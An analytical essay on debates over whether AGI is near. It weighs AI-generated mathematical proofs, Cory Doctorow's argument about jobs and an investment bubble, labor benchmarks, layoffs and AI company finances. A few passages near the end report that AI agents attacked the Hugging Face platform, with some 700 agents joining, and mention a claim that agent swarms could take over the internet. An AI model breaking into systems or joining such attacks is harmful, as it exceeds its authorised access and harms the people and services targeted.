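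He also argued that this proof was different from the earlier ones, because until then people could reasonably suspect that AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. That suspicion still applies to the October release, where the model could succeed on the most suitable 9% of a long list, but not to the Riemann hypothesis, which people had singled out in advance as a warning sign. This is a good reply to the charge of selection, but it concerns one problem in mathematics, so it is little evidence of whether the methods will work elsewhere.

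How far AI's successes in mathematics carry over to other fields probably depends on how easily results can be tested. A computer can check a proof without outside equipment, and developers can repeat this for millions of attempts during training. Programmers can run software, but their tests may miss a security flaw. AI researchers can test a new training method, but a full-scale trial takes a lot of computing power. The results of a business strategy may take years to appear and may depend mostly on luck. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, suggests that AI could end up solving the hardest mathematical problems but struggling to plan a wedding. Such AI would not be AGI in the ordinary sense, but it could still take over a lot of intellectual work.

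### Proofs and new ideas

Two days after the announcement, Marcus also wrote that he had not heard of any new techniques or concepts in the Riemann proof. Hardly anyone could have studied the 17 million lines of code by then, and Alpöge's letter does mention new ideas. Williams is more cautious, saying it is too early to know what other mathematicians will be able to use because the proof is so long and rough.

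Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, had said in a March interview quoted by Williams that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis because they are "pretty sure" that proving it requires either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two previously unconnected areas. Judging by Alpöge's letter, the proof probably contains at least a new connection. Such a connection is a recombination of old areas, and Tao counts it among the achievements that mathematicians value most. Skeptics therefore cannot dismiss a proof as unoriginal just because its parts are familiar.

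In December 2025, Tao wrote that he doubted genuine AGI was within reach of current tools, but that "artificial general cleverness" was becoming a reality. He meant the ability to solve many kinds of hard problems by somewhat ad hoc means, some of which might come from tricks in the training data. This description predates the 2026 results but fits much of the October release well. It fits the new code in the Unique Games proof less well.

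Aaronson distinguishes proving a theorem from understanding it. He expected the Riemann proof to stand, but wrote that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct its ideas for themselves, which will probably take years. He had made a similar point in October about the 372 results. Almost no human understood any of the proofs yet, he said, but once people did, they could use the ideas to do new things.

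The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof must be intelligible and give people insight. By that definition, nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis yet. They are right that mathematicians want insight, but their definition is too strict. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough for any map by having a computer check well over a thousand cases. Many mathematicians found this unsatisfying but came to accept the theorem as proved. People can also learn that something is true before they understand why. By late November, Luke Sernau and collaborators had already rewritten the Riemann proof in about 76,000 lines of Lean, less than a two-hundredth of its original length, and readable explanations were beginning to appear.

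The 2026 results refute the claim that LLM-based systems cannot produce new proofs. The single-prompt results from October are the clearest evidence, because nobody guided the model through them. On this question, critics can no longer accuse proponents of relying on promises. Riley's statement that such a system can only remix existing knowledge is true only if "remixing" includes most of what mathematicians do.

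The claim about new concepts holds up better. None of these systems has yet introduced an idea that reorganized a field, as relativity did in physics. People also posed all of the famous problems, and the mathematician Nicholas Williams told Proofs and Prompts that working out "what the good conjectures should be in the first place" is part of the job. If mathematicians adopted a concept from an AI-written proof and built a new research area on it, that would count strongly against what remains of Riley's argument. The new code in the Unique Games proof could be such a concept. But a standard for AGI that required this would exclude nearly all humans, as Chen and colleagues argued about revolutionary discoveries.

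## Doctorow's argument from jobs and the investment bubble

An AI that can prove theorems may still be unable to do an ordinary job, and Doctorow thinks that the whole investment in AI depends on jobs. In his December 2025 speech, Doctorow argued roughly as follows:

1. A few technology companies dominate their markets so thoroughly that they have little room left to grow.
2. When investors decide that a company has stopped growing, its share price collapses.
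3. These companies therefore always need a new story about growth.
4. Their story about AI is that it will replace workers, and that employers and AI companies will split the saved wages.
5. AI cannot do the workers' jobs, but a salesman can convince their bosses that it can.
6. So the investment is a bubble, and it will burst.

Doctorow does not mention AGI in any of these steps, but they matter to the dispute because they offer another explanation for the investment in AI. If companies would spend hundreds of billions of dollars whether or not AI could replace people, the spending is not evidence that it can.

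### Why a dominant company needs a growth story

Investors often value a company by its price-to-earnings ratio, which is its market value divided by its yearly profit. Growth stocks have high ratios because investors expect their profits to rise. Doctorow gives a ratio of 36 for Amazon and 10 for the retailer Target, which he calls a mature company. At those ratios, a company that earns $1 billion a year would be worth $36 billion as a growth stock and $10 billion as a mature one. If investors reclassified it as mature, it would lose 72% of its value even if its profit stayed the same.

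Expected growth affects a company's share price because, as Doctorow told Salon, a share is a claim on the company's future earnings. Suppose a company pays out all its profit *E*, the profit grows at a yearly rate *g* forever, and investors want a yearly return *r*. The company is then worth *E*/(*r* − *g*). If investors want 10%, a company that never grows is worth 10 times its profit, and one that grows by 7.2% a year is worth about 36 times its profit. Lowering the expected growth to 6.2% cuts the price by more than a quarter.

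Facebook's parent company lost roughly $240 billion in market value in one day in February 2022. Doctorow blames slightly disappointing growth in the United States, but the company had also reported its first fall in daily users and forecast weak revenue.

A high share price is also useful to the company because it can pay employees and buy other companies with shares, which Doctorow says it makes by "typing zeroes into a spreadsheet". Each new share reduces the existing owners' portion of the company, and a company whose share price falls by 72% has to offer more than three times as many shares for the same purchase.

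Doctorow says that AI's success is a secondary goal for executives, though he does not say they expect it to fail. In McGuirk's *Red Pepper* piece, Doctorow says they prefer markets that don't exist yet because nobody disputes a company's claim to an imaginary market, whereas rivals will dispute its claim that it will take over an existing one.

The mechanism is real, but it explains less than Doctorow suggests. In October 2022, Meta's shares fell by almost a quarter in a day after it announced more heavy spending, much of it on the metaverse, Zuckerberg's planned virtual world. The shares nearly tripled the following year, after Meta cut staff and costs. So a growth story supports a share price only when investors believe it. The largest companies were also still growing, with revenue at both Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent, rising by about 15% in their 2025 financial years.

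Some of the spenders have another motive. In September 2025 Zuckerberg said he would rather misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars than be late to superintelligence. He controls most of the votes at Meta, so he can act even if it disappoints other shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic are young companies with no old monopoly to protect, so the argument applies to many of their backers but not to the companies themselves.

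### Investors who need not believe in AI

In *AI solipsists and AI cynics*, Doctorow (2026) adds that people can invest in AI without believing it works. He borrows from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 compared the stock market to a newspaper competition. Readers picked the prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize went to whoever's picks came closest to the most popular ones. A sensible entrant would ignore her own taste and guess what the others would pick. Similarly, an investor who thinks an AI company is worth $10 a share might still pay $40 if she expects to sell at $60.

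In this account, the cynical investor cares whether bosses will buy AI, not whether it can do a job, and she plans to sell her shares before they find out that it doesn't work. Index funds can help her sell because they have to buy any stock that joins the index they track. Doctorow's example in Salon is SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI business.

This improves the argument, which no longer depends on rich investors being fools, but makes it harder to test, because a believer or a cynic could make the same purchase. The argument also fits some backers poorly. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have put much of their money into buildings and chips, which they cannot quickly sell to a more optimistic buyer. Still, Keynes's comparison is a good reason not to treat a high valuation as evidence that AGI is near.

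### The radiologist who takes the blame

In the study of automation, a centaur is a person assisted by a machine. Doctorow's reverse centaur is a person who assists a machine. He gives the example of an Amazon driver whose van contains AI cameras that penalize looking in the wrong direction and report missed quotas. The driver is there because the van cannot steer itself or carry parcels to the door.

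His main example is radiology, which matters to him personally because he has cancer. He would be delighted if his hospital bought software that gave an instant second opinion. A radiologist who now reads 100 X-rays a day might read only 98, because she would look again whenever the software flagged a possible tumor she had missed. Her work would be more accurate but cost slightly more.

Doctorow does not believe anyone would invest hundreds of billions of dollars for that. In the sales pitch he imagines, the hospital fires nine out of ten radiologists, saves $20 million a year and pays half of that to the AI company. The remaining radiologists check the AI's diagnoses. If the number of X-rays stays the same, each radiologist has to check 1,000 a day, which leaves about 29 seconds per X-ray in an eight-hour shift.

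He expects them to fail because of what he calls automation blindness, the inability to stay alert for things that rarely happen. Airport screeners are very good at spotting water bottles, which they see all day, but often miss the guns that government testers smuggle through. If the AI made a serious mistake on one X-ray in a thousand, a radiologist would have to catch about one a day among hundreds of correct diagnoses. When she missed one, the hospital could blame her because she had signed the diagnosis. Doctorow calls her position an "accountability sink", a term he takes from the writer Dan Davies, because she supervises the machine on paper but is really there to take the blame for its mistakes.

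Doctorow goes too far when he calls this kind of vigilance a physical impossibility. Airports keep screeners in practice by adding images of fake weapons to the scans of real bags, and a hospital could do the same with known tumors.

Doctors may also lose skills that they stop using. In August 2025 *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* published a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centers, which had introduced AI that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after it.

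This supports Doctorow's concern about deskilling, though not conclusively. The researchers compared two periods rather than running an experiment, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients might explain part of the drop. They also measured how well doctors work without AI, not how well they catch its errors.

A large Swedish trial counts against his assumption that hospitals must choose between saving money and finding more tumors. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which AI estimated the risk and most low-risk images had only one reader. Screening with AI detected 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. A radiologist still looked at every image, with AI marking suspicious areas. The trial shows that saving labor does not have to make screening worse, though it did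 not test anything like firing nine radiologists in ten.

### Whether AI can do the jobs

Doctorow's claim that "AI can't do your job" could mean that AI cannot do everything a job involves, or that it cannot do enough for an employer to manage with fewer people. The second claim is much stronger. If software makes ten programmers 25% more productive, eight can do the work that previously took ten, even though the software cannot do any one programmer's whole job. Their employer might fire two people, or keep all ten and produce more.

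METR (2026) has run two experiments on how AI affects the speed of experienced open-source programmers. In the first, in early 2025, 16 programmers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and the researchers randomly allowed or banned AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

The second experiment began in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. This time, tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten programmers who returned from the first experiment, and 4% less for the new recruits. Both margins of error include no effect.

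METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks for which AI was banned.

The first experiment had a similar problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes withholding important or daunting tasks, and warns that people would be wrong to cite the result even three months later. METR's work therefore no longer supports the claim that AI slows good programmers down, and it doesn't reliably measure how much time AI saves them.

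#### Freelance projects

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests the stronger claim that AI can replace a person for a whole piece of work. It covers 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects took a median of 11.5 hours and cost an average of $633. Reviewers compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it.

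Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported a score of 2.5% for the best early system, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 41.3% for the model of that name, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The best score has therefore risen more than sixteenfold in little over a year.

Doctorow's claim is now false for about two in five of these projects but still true for most. Even among remote jobs, the index leaves out those that involve dealing directly with clients or whose results take a long time to judge.

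An employer would also need to save money. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 use up to $150 of computing on each project. If every attempt had used the full amount, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, more than the average freelancer charged. With a 41.3% success rate and the same spending per attempt, the cost would fall to about $360, plus the wages of someone to check the results.

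Sorting them can be hard. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom, but it had used an image generator, and the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed. The center also built an AI judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers accepted 6.25%. This is good evidence for Doctorow's warning that AI makes mistakes that look like competent work.

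#### The work of an employee

Most jobs involve more than completing separate commissions. The research group Epoch AI tested AI on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. In October 2026 it gave 11 of these tasks to six models and concluded that AI could "not yet" automate Epoch (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models met about 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) then tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. These results fit Doctorow's claim well, although 11 tasks at one organization are a small sample.

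His book relies on weaker evidence. According to Ethics Unwrapped, the book cites an MIT study in which 95% of companies' AI deployments had no measurable effect on profits. The 2025 study drew on about 50 interviews, 153 survey responses and a review of about 300 public projects. A project can fail to raise profits within months because a company chose the wrong task or because its staff ignored the software. The same researchers found that at over 90% of the companies they surveyed, workers regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs, which suggests that they found the tools useful.

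### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

If Doctorow is right, bosses are firing people whom AI cannot replace. The main US data on this come from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks employers' announced job cuts and the reasons given. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, up 71% from October (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They attributed 28% of these cuts to AI and a third to market and economic conditions (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026).

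The monthly figures vary widely. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, reports 20,992 AI-related job cuts in November, more than 16 times October's figure. The total for January to November was 142,393, which is 21% of all announced cuts and 160% more than in the same period of 2025.

But employers announced 41% fewer cuts of all kinds than in the same months of 2025. The 142,393 AI-related cuts amount to less than 0.1% of the roughly 160 million jobs on US payrolls. Employers did shed 6,000 jobs in November, when they were expected to add 90,000, but unemployment was only 4% (Scripps News, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). AI has clearly not replaced workers on anything like the scale investors are hoping for.

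Employers' stated reasons for layoffs also need caution. An employer that blames AI may already have software that does the work, may only expect to have it, or may want a more flattering explanation than falling sales. Doctorow's argument is about employers that only expect to have it. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports a sensible test from Challenger and the labor-data firm Lightcast: a company's plan should name the work that AI will change. Procter & Gamble comes closer to meeting this test than most companies, with a plan to cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply staff through automation by 2030.

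The Swedish payments company Klarna made the mistake Doctorow describes. In 2024 it said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. The following year, its chief executive said that cutting costs had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna began recruiting people again. Similar reversals at many employers would support Doctorow's account far better than the layoff announcements do.

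Doctorow has probably misjudged who is most at risk. He expects bosses to target senior programmers, who are expensive and sometimes lead protests. But according to the studies 中财网 mentions, AI has so far affected people early in their careers more.

### Spending, revenue and losses

Doctorow makes the financial case most fully in his September 2025 post *The real (economic) AI apocalypse is nigh*, where he argues that AI companies cannot become profitable. Following Zitron, he contrasts them with Amazon and other early web companies, which lost money at first but became cheaper to run with each generation of technology and earned more with each new customer. He says each generation of AI costs far more than the last, and every new customer adds to the losses.

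Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on data centers and other equipment in 2025, and in early 2026 they told investors they planned to spend a combined total of about $650 billion that year. Doctorow's total of $1.4 trillion is less clear, because in July 2026 he described it in one place as money already spent and in another as money committed. For the second description, *Red Pepper* links to an October 2025 Reuters story about Altman's plans for OpenAI, which were promises to spend over the coming years.

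Revenue is much smaller but growing quickly. OpenAI said its annualized revenue reached more than $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024. Anthropic reported annualized revenue of $14 billion in February 2026. Doctorow quotes the consultancy Bain's estimate that the industry will need $2 trillion a year in revenue by 2030 to justify its investments. That is nearly sixty times the two companies' combined figure, though other companies also sell AI.

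Microsoft, which owns about 27% of OpenAI, disclosed in a filing that OpenAI's losses had reduced Microsoft's profit by $3.1 billion between July and September 2025. This implies that OpenAI lost more than $11 billion in those three months.

#### Whether each model pays for itself

Amodei offers a different reading of such losses. In an August 2025 interview, he described an imaginary company that spends $100 million training a model, which earns $200 million the next year. In that second year, the company spends $1 billion training a better model, so it reports a loss of $800 million. The better model earns $2 billion the following year, but the company spends $10 billion that year training the next one. Every model earns twice what it cost to train, yet the company's losses keep growing until it stops increasing its spending on training.

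This reply works only if customers pay more than it costs to serve them. In late 2025 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had about 70% of its revenue from paying users left after covering the cost of running the models for them. If that is correct, Doctorow is wrong that every new customer adds to the losses, though free users still add to them.

In his September 2026 column, Doctorow rejects claims that AI companies have already become profitable, because those claims depend on a definition of profit that standard accounting rules do not recognize. He also makes a better objection, which applies even if the companies earn money on each customer. The companies compare themselves to a railway, which is expensive to build but profitable to run. Doctorow replies that a rival will immediately build a faster line next to it. Customers can easily switch, and makers of AI gadgets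 told him they could change chatbots with a click.

In Amodei's example, if a rival took the customers after six months, the first model would bring in only $100 million and make no profit. Price cuts are a sign of this competition. Anthropic charges 20% less for Fable 5.2 than it did for Fable 5.1, even though Fable 5.2 scored more than twice as high on the Remote Labor Index. The lower price shows that customers are getting some of the gains, but not that Anthropic is losing money, since running costs may have fallen too.

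#### Circular deals and other errors

Doctorow also objects that AI companies pass the same money around. In his example, the chipmaker Nvidia invests tens of billions of dollars in a data-center company, which spends the money on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia reports the sales as revenue and also owns part of the company. If the company succeeds, Nvidia has made a sale and a good investment, but if it fails, Nvidia has in effect given the chips away.

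Such deals make demand look stronger than it is, but some turn out smaller than announced. In September 2025 Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, but two months later it warned in a filing that the companies might never reach a final agreement. It invested $30 billion in 2026 instead. Most of the largest buyers of Nvidia's chips, such as Microsoft and Meta, pay for them largely from the profits of their other businesses.

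Doctorow gets two facts wrong. In the 2025 post, he agrees with a student who says that seven AI companies with no way to become profitable make up a third of the stock market. The seven largest technology companies make up about that share, but they are among the most profitable businesses in the world. Nvidia alone earned $73 billion in the year to January 2025. He also writes that it is normal for tens of thousands of chips to burn out during a 54-day training run. The 54-day Llama 3 run that Meta described in 2024 used only 16,384 chips and had 419 unexpected interruptions, not all of them caused by the chips.

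His claim that the chips lose their value quickly is stronger. If $100 billion of chips last six years, they cost a company about $17 billion a year, but if they last only three, they cost about $33 billion. Companies often assume five or six years in their accounts, so their reported profits depend partly on that guess.

#### What economists expect

Economists disagree about the benefits. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel Prize that year, estimated that AI would affect about 4.6% of the tasks in the economy within ten years and cut the total cost of those tasks by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade, too little to justify spending on this scale. But his figures came from early studies of chatbots. If AI affected 40% of tasks with the same savings, the gain would be nearly 6%.

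Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, said in October 2025 that the AI boom differed from the dot-com bubble because the most highly valued companies had earnings. The same month, the Bank of England warned of a growing risk of a sharp fall in share prices. They can both be right, because a profitable company can still be overpriced. There is strong evidence that many AI investments will lose money, but it does not support Doctorow's claim that the industry can never be profitable.

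### What a crash would mean for AGI

Altman himself said in August 2025 that investors as a whole were "overexcited about AI", and in the same conversation called AI the most important thing to happen in a very long time. Both statements can be true. British railway shares lost more than half their value between 1845 and 1850, while the length of the network more than doubled. The Nasdaq stock index fell by 78% after the dot-com bubble burst in 2000, but the internet still went on to change daily life.

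Doctorow accepts that some bubbles leave something useful behind. His own internet connection uses fiber-optic cable left over from WorldCom, a telecom company that collapsed in 2002 after a huge accounting fraud. From the AI bubble he expects cheap chips, people skilled in applied statistics, and open models that anyone can run. The chips will not last as long as the cable, so a crash might leave less equipment behind than earlier crashes did, though the published research and the models' weights would not wear out.

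A crash could still delay AGI, perhaps by years. OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on new investment to train larger models, and would have to cut back if that investment stopped. Google could continue more slowly, using its advertising income. The effect of a crash would depend on whether AGI needs much more computing power or better ideas, and share prices are not evidence of which it needs.

Doctorow also predicts that when the money runs out, companies will shut down their largest models, and nobody will do the jobs of the workers those models replaced. This is hard to reconcile with his September column, where he says that Chinese models that anyone can download are only four months behind the leading American ones. Epoch puts the gap at six to seven months in cybersecurity. Employers could therefore keep using AI nearly as good as before, as long as somebody could afford to run it.

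There could be a bubble even if AI could do every job. Suppose a worker earns $80,000 a year and an AI company offers a perfect replacement for $40,000, as in the sales pitch that Doctorow describes. A rival could offer an equally good system for $20,000, and competition might push the price down to the cost of running it, say $5,000. Employers and their customers would save a lot of money, but the investors who had paid for the AI might never get theirs back. The low switching costs that make Doctorow doubt the companies' profits would also apply to AGI.

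Doctorow grants that if AI could do people's jobs, "this would still be a problem", because society would have to decide what to do with everyone who lost their job. Most of his economic argument would still apply in that case. Dominant companies would still want to promise investors growth, investors would still bet on what other investors believe, and a hospital could still keep a radiologist on staff to take the blame.

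Doctorow would lose his main argument for an alliance between workers and the public if AI did the workers' jobs well. He wants patients to side with radiologists because, he argues, AI will give patients worse care. He admits that if AI made good radiology almost free for everyone, a person worried about cancer might reasonably accept it and support retraining or a basic income for America's 32,000 radiologists.

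## Whether talk of AGI is marketing or a faith

If AI companies need a story about growth, as Doctorow argues, they have a reason to say that AGI is near whether or not it is. Critics often go on to conclude that it is not near. This runs together three claims that need different evidence:

1. *Announcements of AGI benefit the companies.* Funding rounds, share prices and friendly laws can show this, after subtracting whatever the announcements cost in lawsuits and regulation.

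2. *The companies make the announcements because of the benefit.* This takes evidence about people's reasons, such as private messages that contradict public statements, or forecasts that change whenever an executive's interests do.

3. *The announcements are false.* Only evidence about AI can show this.

A company's financial motive for making a claim doesn't show whether the claim is true. Pfizer stood to make billions of dollars when it announced in November 2020 that its Covid vaccine worked, and the vaccine did work. In a trial of about 43,000 people, 162 of those who received a placebo fell ill with Covid, compared with 8 of those who received the vaccine. The blood-testing company Theranos had the same motive when it falsely claimed that its machines worked.

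An unsupported announcement that AGI is near is weaker evidence when the speaker has a motive to make it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI will arrive within five years. If disinterested experts would announce this 80% of the time when it was true and 20% of the time when it was false, their announcement should raise the estimate to 50%. Executives who need investors might announce it 95% of the time when it was true and 90% of the time when it was false, so their announcement should raise the estimate only to about 21%. A listener can therefore more or less ignore the executives, but their motive is not a reason to lower the estimate below 20%.

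All this applies to unsupported claims. A company's motives hardly matter when it releases something outsiders can check, such as a proof in Lean.

### Criti-hype

In a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's boasts. Such critics think they are opposing the company, but they help advertise its product. They also draw attention away from the problems people already face and toward what Vinsel, borrowing from the historian David Brock, calls "wishful worries", problems that it would be nice to have.

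Doctorow took up the idea the same year. His favorite example was Facebook, as Belshaw recounts in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*. Critics warned that Facebook's targeted advertising could control people's minds, which is roughly what its salespeople were telling advertisers. Doctorow calls this supposed power a "mind-control ray". He has since applied the term "criti-hype" to alarm about superintelligence.

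The AI Now Institute similarly argues that warnings of extinction make flawed systems seem all-powerful, encourage an arms race with China, and lead more people to adopt the technology. Some support for this comes from inside the industry. In 2023 Altman posted that Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AGI, had done more than anyone else to accelerate it, and had got many people at OpenAI interested in the subject.

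The label fits best when a critic's only source for a machine's power is the company selling it. That was largely true of claims that Facebook could control minds, and experiments on political advertising have mostly found small effects. It is less true of AI in 2026. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the evaluators at METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. A critic who cites that investigation has a source other than the seller. But Amodei went on to say that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, and anyone who repeats that claim without further evidence is relying on a seller's word.

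### The antitrust argument

Doctorow's most specific version of the marketing argument appeared on his blog on September 16, two days before his column in The Nerve. Doctorow (2026), in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, reasons as follows:

1. Because customers can switch chatbots so easily, the companies are stuck in what Doctorow calls a Red Queen's race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.
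2. The companies could escape by agreeing not to compete. But this would break antitrust law, and it would leave the market to Chinese models that anyone can download.
3. If the government believed that superintelligence might kill everyone, it would permit the agreement and ban the Chinese models.
4. So the companies have a reason to spread that fear.

He gives three older cases as evidence that technology companies want to stop competing. The strongest is a set of agreements not to recruit one another's engineers. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe paid $415 million in 2015 to settle a lawsuit over them. He also says Google pays Apple more than $20 billion a year to stay out of the search market. The payments are for making Google the default search engine on Apple's devices, though a court found in 2024 that such deals illegally protected Google's monopoly. The third case, an advertising deal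 between Google and Facebook, is weaker because a federal judge dismissed the collusion claim in 2022. These cases make collusion by large technology companies easy to believe, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist when the recruitment agreements were in force.

Many other writers agree with Doctorow. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, the antitrust writer Matt Stoller (2026) accuses executives of having "engineered a slow-motion panic" while their companies compete with one another and with cheaper Chinese models. On the right, Coulter (2026) argues in *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!* that AI companies benefit from alarm about AI, and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* calls Amodei's fears convenient for crushing his competition.

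### What the companies asked governments for

In June 2026 Amodei published a policy essay and a legislative proposal for testing the most advanced models. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, complained that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans wait for driving licenses. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) replied that plenty of industries do well under safety regulation.

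On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack showed what misbehaving agents could do. Under his plan, each leading company would first let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

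Amodei said that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

The companies have asked for help against China too. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and says export controls on chips have protected their advantage. These controls make it harder for Chinese companies to train new models but do not stop Americans from using the ones already released. In March 2025, OpenAI came closer to what Doctorow describes when it urged the US government to consider banning models from DeepSeek and similar Chinese companies.

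So the requests fit Doctorow's account fairly well, although he published it four days after Amodei's essay, too late to count as a prediction. But sincere fear would have led to nearly the same requests. Suppose two rivals each earn 10 if both race and 15 if both slow down, because slowing down saves money on training. If only one slows down, it earns 2 and the other earns 20. Each company then does better by racing, whatever its rival does. A company that cares only about profit therefore wants an agreement it can rely on. So does a company that fears a catastrophe, because slowing down alone would lose it customers without making the world much safer. Neither company would want to slow down while Chinese companies caught up.

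The details of an agreement would be better evidence of motive. Companies that only wanted easier profits would try to fix prices or divide up customers, and keep outsiders away. Amodei's plan limits the pace of AI development, does not mention prices, and brings in outside evaluators whose job includes reporting incidents. This counts somewhat in his favor, but the evaluators cost little compared with what companies might save in a slower race.

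Doctorow also assumes too much about the government. He writes that once the government accepts that superintelligence is a risk, it "*must*" grant the companies a consent decree. A consent decree is a court-approved settlement that usually restricts a company. The Justice Department can tell companies that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, but customers could still sue, and only Congress could give the companies a lasting exemption.

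The White House resisted a slowdown, and *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists Trump's opposition among the main obstacles. On September 29 six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Those terms are the opposite of a truce, though they fit Stoller's complaint that the companies are writing their own rules. By November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 and Anthropic was charging less for its best model than for the previous one, so the companies were evidently still competing.

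AI companies can also seek antitrust relief without raising fears about AI. They want to warn one another about distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of theirs. Just Security reports that uncertainty about antitrust law has limited this sharing, and that the administration has already promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. The companies therefore have a commercial reason to cooperate, as Doctorow suspects, but they did not need stories about extinction to get the government's sympathy.

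In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and wanted to keep the export controls. His essays are also partly advertisements. Mowshowitz, who shares many of his fears, complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei always opens with AI's great potential and asserts, without really arguing for it, that things can turn out well.

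Some criticism of the companies does not depend on whether the fear is real. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf grants for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine, but in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) he points out that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public, and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. The leader gains the most if everyone slows down and keeps their current position. Karpf concludes that people should take Amodei just seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" but still propose a way to hold safety talks. Their position is easier to defend than Doctorow's because it holds up whether or not the danger is real.

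### Replies to the marketing argument

Proponents reply that people were warning about intelligent machines long before these companies existed. Alan Turing said in a 1951 radio broadcast, quoted in Heaven's MIT Technology Review essay, that people should at some stage expect machines "to take control". In 2000, a decade before DeepMind and 15 years before OpenAI, Yudkowsky co-founded a nonprofit that soon devoted itself to preventing an AI disaster.

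This refutes the idea that the companies invented the fear, but they could still be exploiting it. The people issuing the warnings also helped to create the industry. Yudkowsky, for example, reportedly introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel, who became one of the company's first big backers. An old warning is also not evidence that the danger is near, and Turing gave no date for his.

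A better reply is that some people repeat the warnings against their own interests. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped its threat to take the shares. On September 9, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he had worked on training models, and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Stoller describes Coxon's posts as part of the panic that executives engineered, but such an accusation from a departing employee, when Anthropic was expected to go public within weeks, seems unlikely to be marketing.

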